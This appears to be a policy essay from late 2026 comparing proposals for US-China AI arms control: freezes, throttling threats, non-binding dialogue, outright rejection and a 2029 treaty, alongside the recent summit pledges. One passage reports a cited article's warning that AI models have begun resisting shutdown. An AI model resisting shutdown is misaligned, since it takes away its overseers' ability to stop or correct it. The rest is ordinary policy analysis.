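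The earlier cases partly support McGuire. A follower that expects to fall further behind gains from a freeze, although the Soviet Union refused one in 1964 while the American missile force was growing quickly. McGuire is less convincing on verification. He says that any agreement with China now would be impossible to verify, but that after a pressure campaign China would comply because it feared detection. He expects superior American AI to make detection possible, but doesn't explain how it would find a secret Chinese project.

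Widening the lead would also take time. McGuire thinks tighter controls could increase it from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. Even if Chinese progress stopped, that would take ten to sixteen months, because a lead can't grow by more than a month each month. If China continued at half the American pace, it would take twenty to thirty-two months, so an effort that began in December 2026 would reach the target between August 2028 and August 2029. Anthropic expects AI that transforms the economy and the military balance by 2028, and Amodei's worst fears concern 2027.

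Qian, a researcher who studies Chinese AI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable with slowing down. Nobody had a clear answer. She thinks the obstacle is partly psychological, because tests have consistently shown China behind, yet people keep saying it is about to catch up. In 1950, Dean Acheson's policy of negotiating from strength also left open how much strength was enough.

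### Threatening to slow China down

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) start from the view that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They argue that the United States should therefore be ready to threaten "throttling" to obtain a deal that slows both sides. The obvious target is China's supply of American computing power.

In the earlier example of two states dividing a prize, a leader three years ahead would accept as little as 53 per cent, and the follower would concede up to 63. If throttling extended the lead to ten years, the follower would concede up to 75 per cent, but the leader would accept no less than 65. The United States would get better terms, but the range of acceptable deals would be no wider.

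The threat makes a deal easier if carrying it out would hurt both countries. Suppose throttling made each side lose another 5 per cent of the prize a year, the leader through lost sales and the follower through lost progress. The leader would then accept 60 per cent, and the follower would concede up to 80 per cent. A harsher threat could still fail if Beijing refused to make permanent concessions. The United States could address that objection by offering limits that favour it for a few years and then become equal.

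China would also want assurance that the threat would not return after China had slowed down. American chip policy offers little. The Biden administration issued a global rule on AI chips in its last days in office. The Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and formally cancelled it in November 2026.

### Talking without limits, or refusing to bargain

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, supports talks on shared dangers and crisis communication but opposes any binding limit. Its *AI Dialogue with China* warns that a treaty partner may leave and build freely, as Japan did with its navy, or stay and cheat, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. It argues that either would hurt the side that keeps its word.

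Both examples are weaker than they look, because Japan gave full notice and Soviet cheating did the United States little harm. Cheating on an AI limit would be more dangerous, because American companies and armed forces depend on the technology. The institute is also right that AI has no equivalent of a ship's tonnage. The nearest substitutes are the number of chips and the computing power used in training.

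The R Street Institute also worries that the talks could drift towards enforceable limits on AI, because binding commitments look like achievements at a summit. It thinks the Treasury, which led the American side in 2026, should not set technical standards for AI safety.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject AI arms control altogether. They argue that Beijing wants it because China expects to cheat while American law forces American companies to comply, and because China is behind and so gains by slowing everyone else. They want the United States to deny China advanced chips and the tools to make them, and to advance as fast as possible.

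Their first reason is serious if inspectors could not detect cheating. Their second applies only to some limits. A limit that both sides obeyed would help the United States if China would otherwise catch up. Their article also warns that AI models have started to resist being shut down, which fits poorly with advice to go faster. They say Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote the section containing this warning.

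### An agreement in 2029

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose figures Gan used, offers a later timetable. In its Plan A, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, and AI development pauses in 2035.

The governments could use the six years between the two dates to count chips, try out inspections and learn how the other side responds to a suspected violation before either had to stop. They would then not have to spend the pause on preparations, while the response window may be shrinking. But they would need to control chips from the start. Even if computing power only doubled every year, there would be 64 times as much of it in 2035 as in 2029, and a cheater could hide much more.

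Waiting until 2029 would not necessarily improve the American bargaining position. The scenario behind Gan's model has China about six months behind in 2029, roughly the same gap that Epoch AI's comparison shows now. Any benefit from waiting would therefore have to come from better verification or a stronger political will to agree. Amodei and Anthropic may also be right that AI will become dangerous before then, in which case the agreement would come too late.

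The date of an agreement therefore matters less than the work that has to come first. Governments that want an enforceable treaty in 2029 would need to start tracking chips well before then.

### Beijing's objections

Chinese officials say they want to cooperate on AI safety, but they reject several American assumptions. China Central Television, the state broadcaster, published the fullest statement of their conditions before the September talks. In that post, as the Center for American Progress describes it, the broadcaster asked Washington to separate genuine security threats from competition over technology. It also demanded that the United States prove any rules would apply equally to its own companies, starting with an investigation and outside audits of firms such as Anthropic.

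The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has mostly met the second condition. State attorneys general are investigating OpenAI, and the federal government already restricts some American releases while exempting Chinese open-weight models. This assessment seems generous. Beijing could reasonably ask for more, because the federal rules are secret and the Illinois law will not require outside audits of the most advanced models until January 2028.

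The first condition is harder to satisfy because the same action can serve both purposes. Bessent defends the American lead as protection against Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks. The lead also helps American companies win customers. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected to the chip rule of 16 November, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), published in the state-owned newspaper Global Times.

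Chinese distrust of arms control is long-standing. McGuire reports that leading Chinese military strategists describe it as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages, and believe that Soviet concessions to the United States contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. A proposal to freeze AI at present levels would fit their description of arms control, because it would preserve the American lead.

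The broadcaster's post did leave one opening by mentioning joint testing and possible regulation of capabilities that could "genuinely cause serious harm". A ban on releasing models that help people make biological weapons might qualify, since it would protect both governments and need not preserve the American lead. But the post was not a formal offer, and neither government has said publicly how joint testing would work.

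### What the two governments have agreed

In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The next round of diplomacy began with Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Bessent was to lead a follow-up dialogue in September, although reports beforehand disagreed about whether it would cover AI. According to the Center for American Progress, the Americans had suggested that companies in both countries police themselves and share information about AI-driven cyberattacks. Bessent had already ruled out going further, saying on 8 September that the United States could not pause because China would not.

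When Xi visited Washington later that month, he and Trump agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes the result of the first two meetings on AI as an agreement to improve communication about its risks.

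On 19 November they met again in Shenzhen. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He first referred to "any military decisions", which would cover a single drone strike, but then to launching a "major military operation", which would exclude smaller uses of AI. The Chinese account in Global Times is broader and vaguer, with Xi calling on both countries to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control.

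BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders also agreed to "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Neither Bessent's account nor the Chinese account confirms this, and nobody has published any terms.

| Step | What it covers | Agreed limit on capability? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear pledge, 2024 | Who decides to use nuclear weapons | No |
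| AI safety channel, September 2026 | Communication | No |
| American chip rule, November 2026 | Chinese companies' access to chips | No, the United States imposed it alone |
| Military pledge, Shenzhen, November 2026 | How armed forces use AI | No |
| "Minimum guardrails", Shenzhen, November 2026 | Unknown | Unconfirmed |

The confirmed agreements cover communication and the use of AI. They leave both countries free to train larger models, make more chips and give AI to their armed forces. Bessent said that the military pledge had nothing to do with competition and that American companies needed to stay ahead.

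That may be why the two governments could agree. A human-control pledge does not reduce the leader's advantage or require the follower to stay behind. It is also almost impossible to check, because a rival would have to see inside a command centre to know whether a person or a computer made a decision. The pledge could still be useful if officers on both sides take it seriously, and a communication channel could keep an AI accident from being mistaken for an attack. But neither shows whether the two countries could agree on limits.

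Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They are likely to spend much of that meeting on tariffs and the trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027. Trump has told Fox News that the United States might sell China its Blackwell chips in two or three years, once better ones exist, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. If the administration wanted to trade chips for AI limits, it would have asked for something in return before saying it might sell them.

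### What each position takes for granted

The proposals disagree about how knowledge spreads, whether each side could detect the other's cheating, and how dangerous the race is. They disagree less about the size of the US lead.

| Position | Main assumption | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Discuss a slowdown now (Center for American Progress) | Risk: both governments fear losing control of AI | China asks only for chips and offers no restraint |
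| Threaten to throttle (Salib) | Diffusion: China needs American technology, and will slow down if it can hope for equality | China replaces American chips quickly |
| Stay ahead while slowing (Amodei and Anthropic) | Diffusion and risk: controls can widen the lead before AI becomes too dangerous | The lead stays at six or seven months |
| Pressure with narrow talks (McGuire) | Diffusion: a growing gap will make China accept limits | China falls further behind and still refuses |
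| Talk but sign no limits (R Street Institute) | Visibility: cheating is easy to hide | Trials show that inspectors can find large training runs |
| Reject arms control (Dodge and Hochberg) | Visibility and risk: China will cheat undetected, and racing is the safer choice | Accidents become worse as AI improves |
| Agree in 2029 (Plan A) | Risk: the danger stays manageable until then | A disaster or a decisive advance before 2029 |

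A year or so of the new chip rule should show whether controls can widen the lead. If China is still six or seven months behind at the end of 2027, the case for waiting for a larger gap will be much weaker. If the gap has doubled, McGuire and Anthropic will have been right about chips, though that alone will not show that China is willing to negotiate.

Washington could learn sooner how well it can detect hidden data centres by searching for them at home, where it can check its answers. Learning how seriously Chinese leaders take the danger would be harder. The September channel may help a little, because a government's questions after an accident, and its openness about its own accidents, can reveal more about its fears than a summit speech does.
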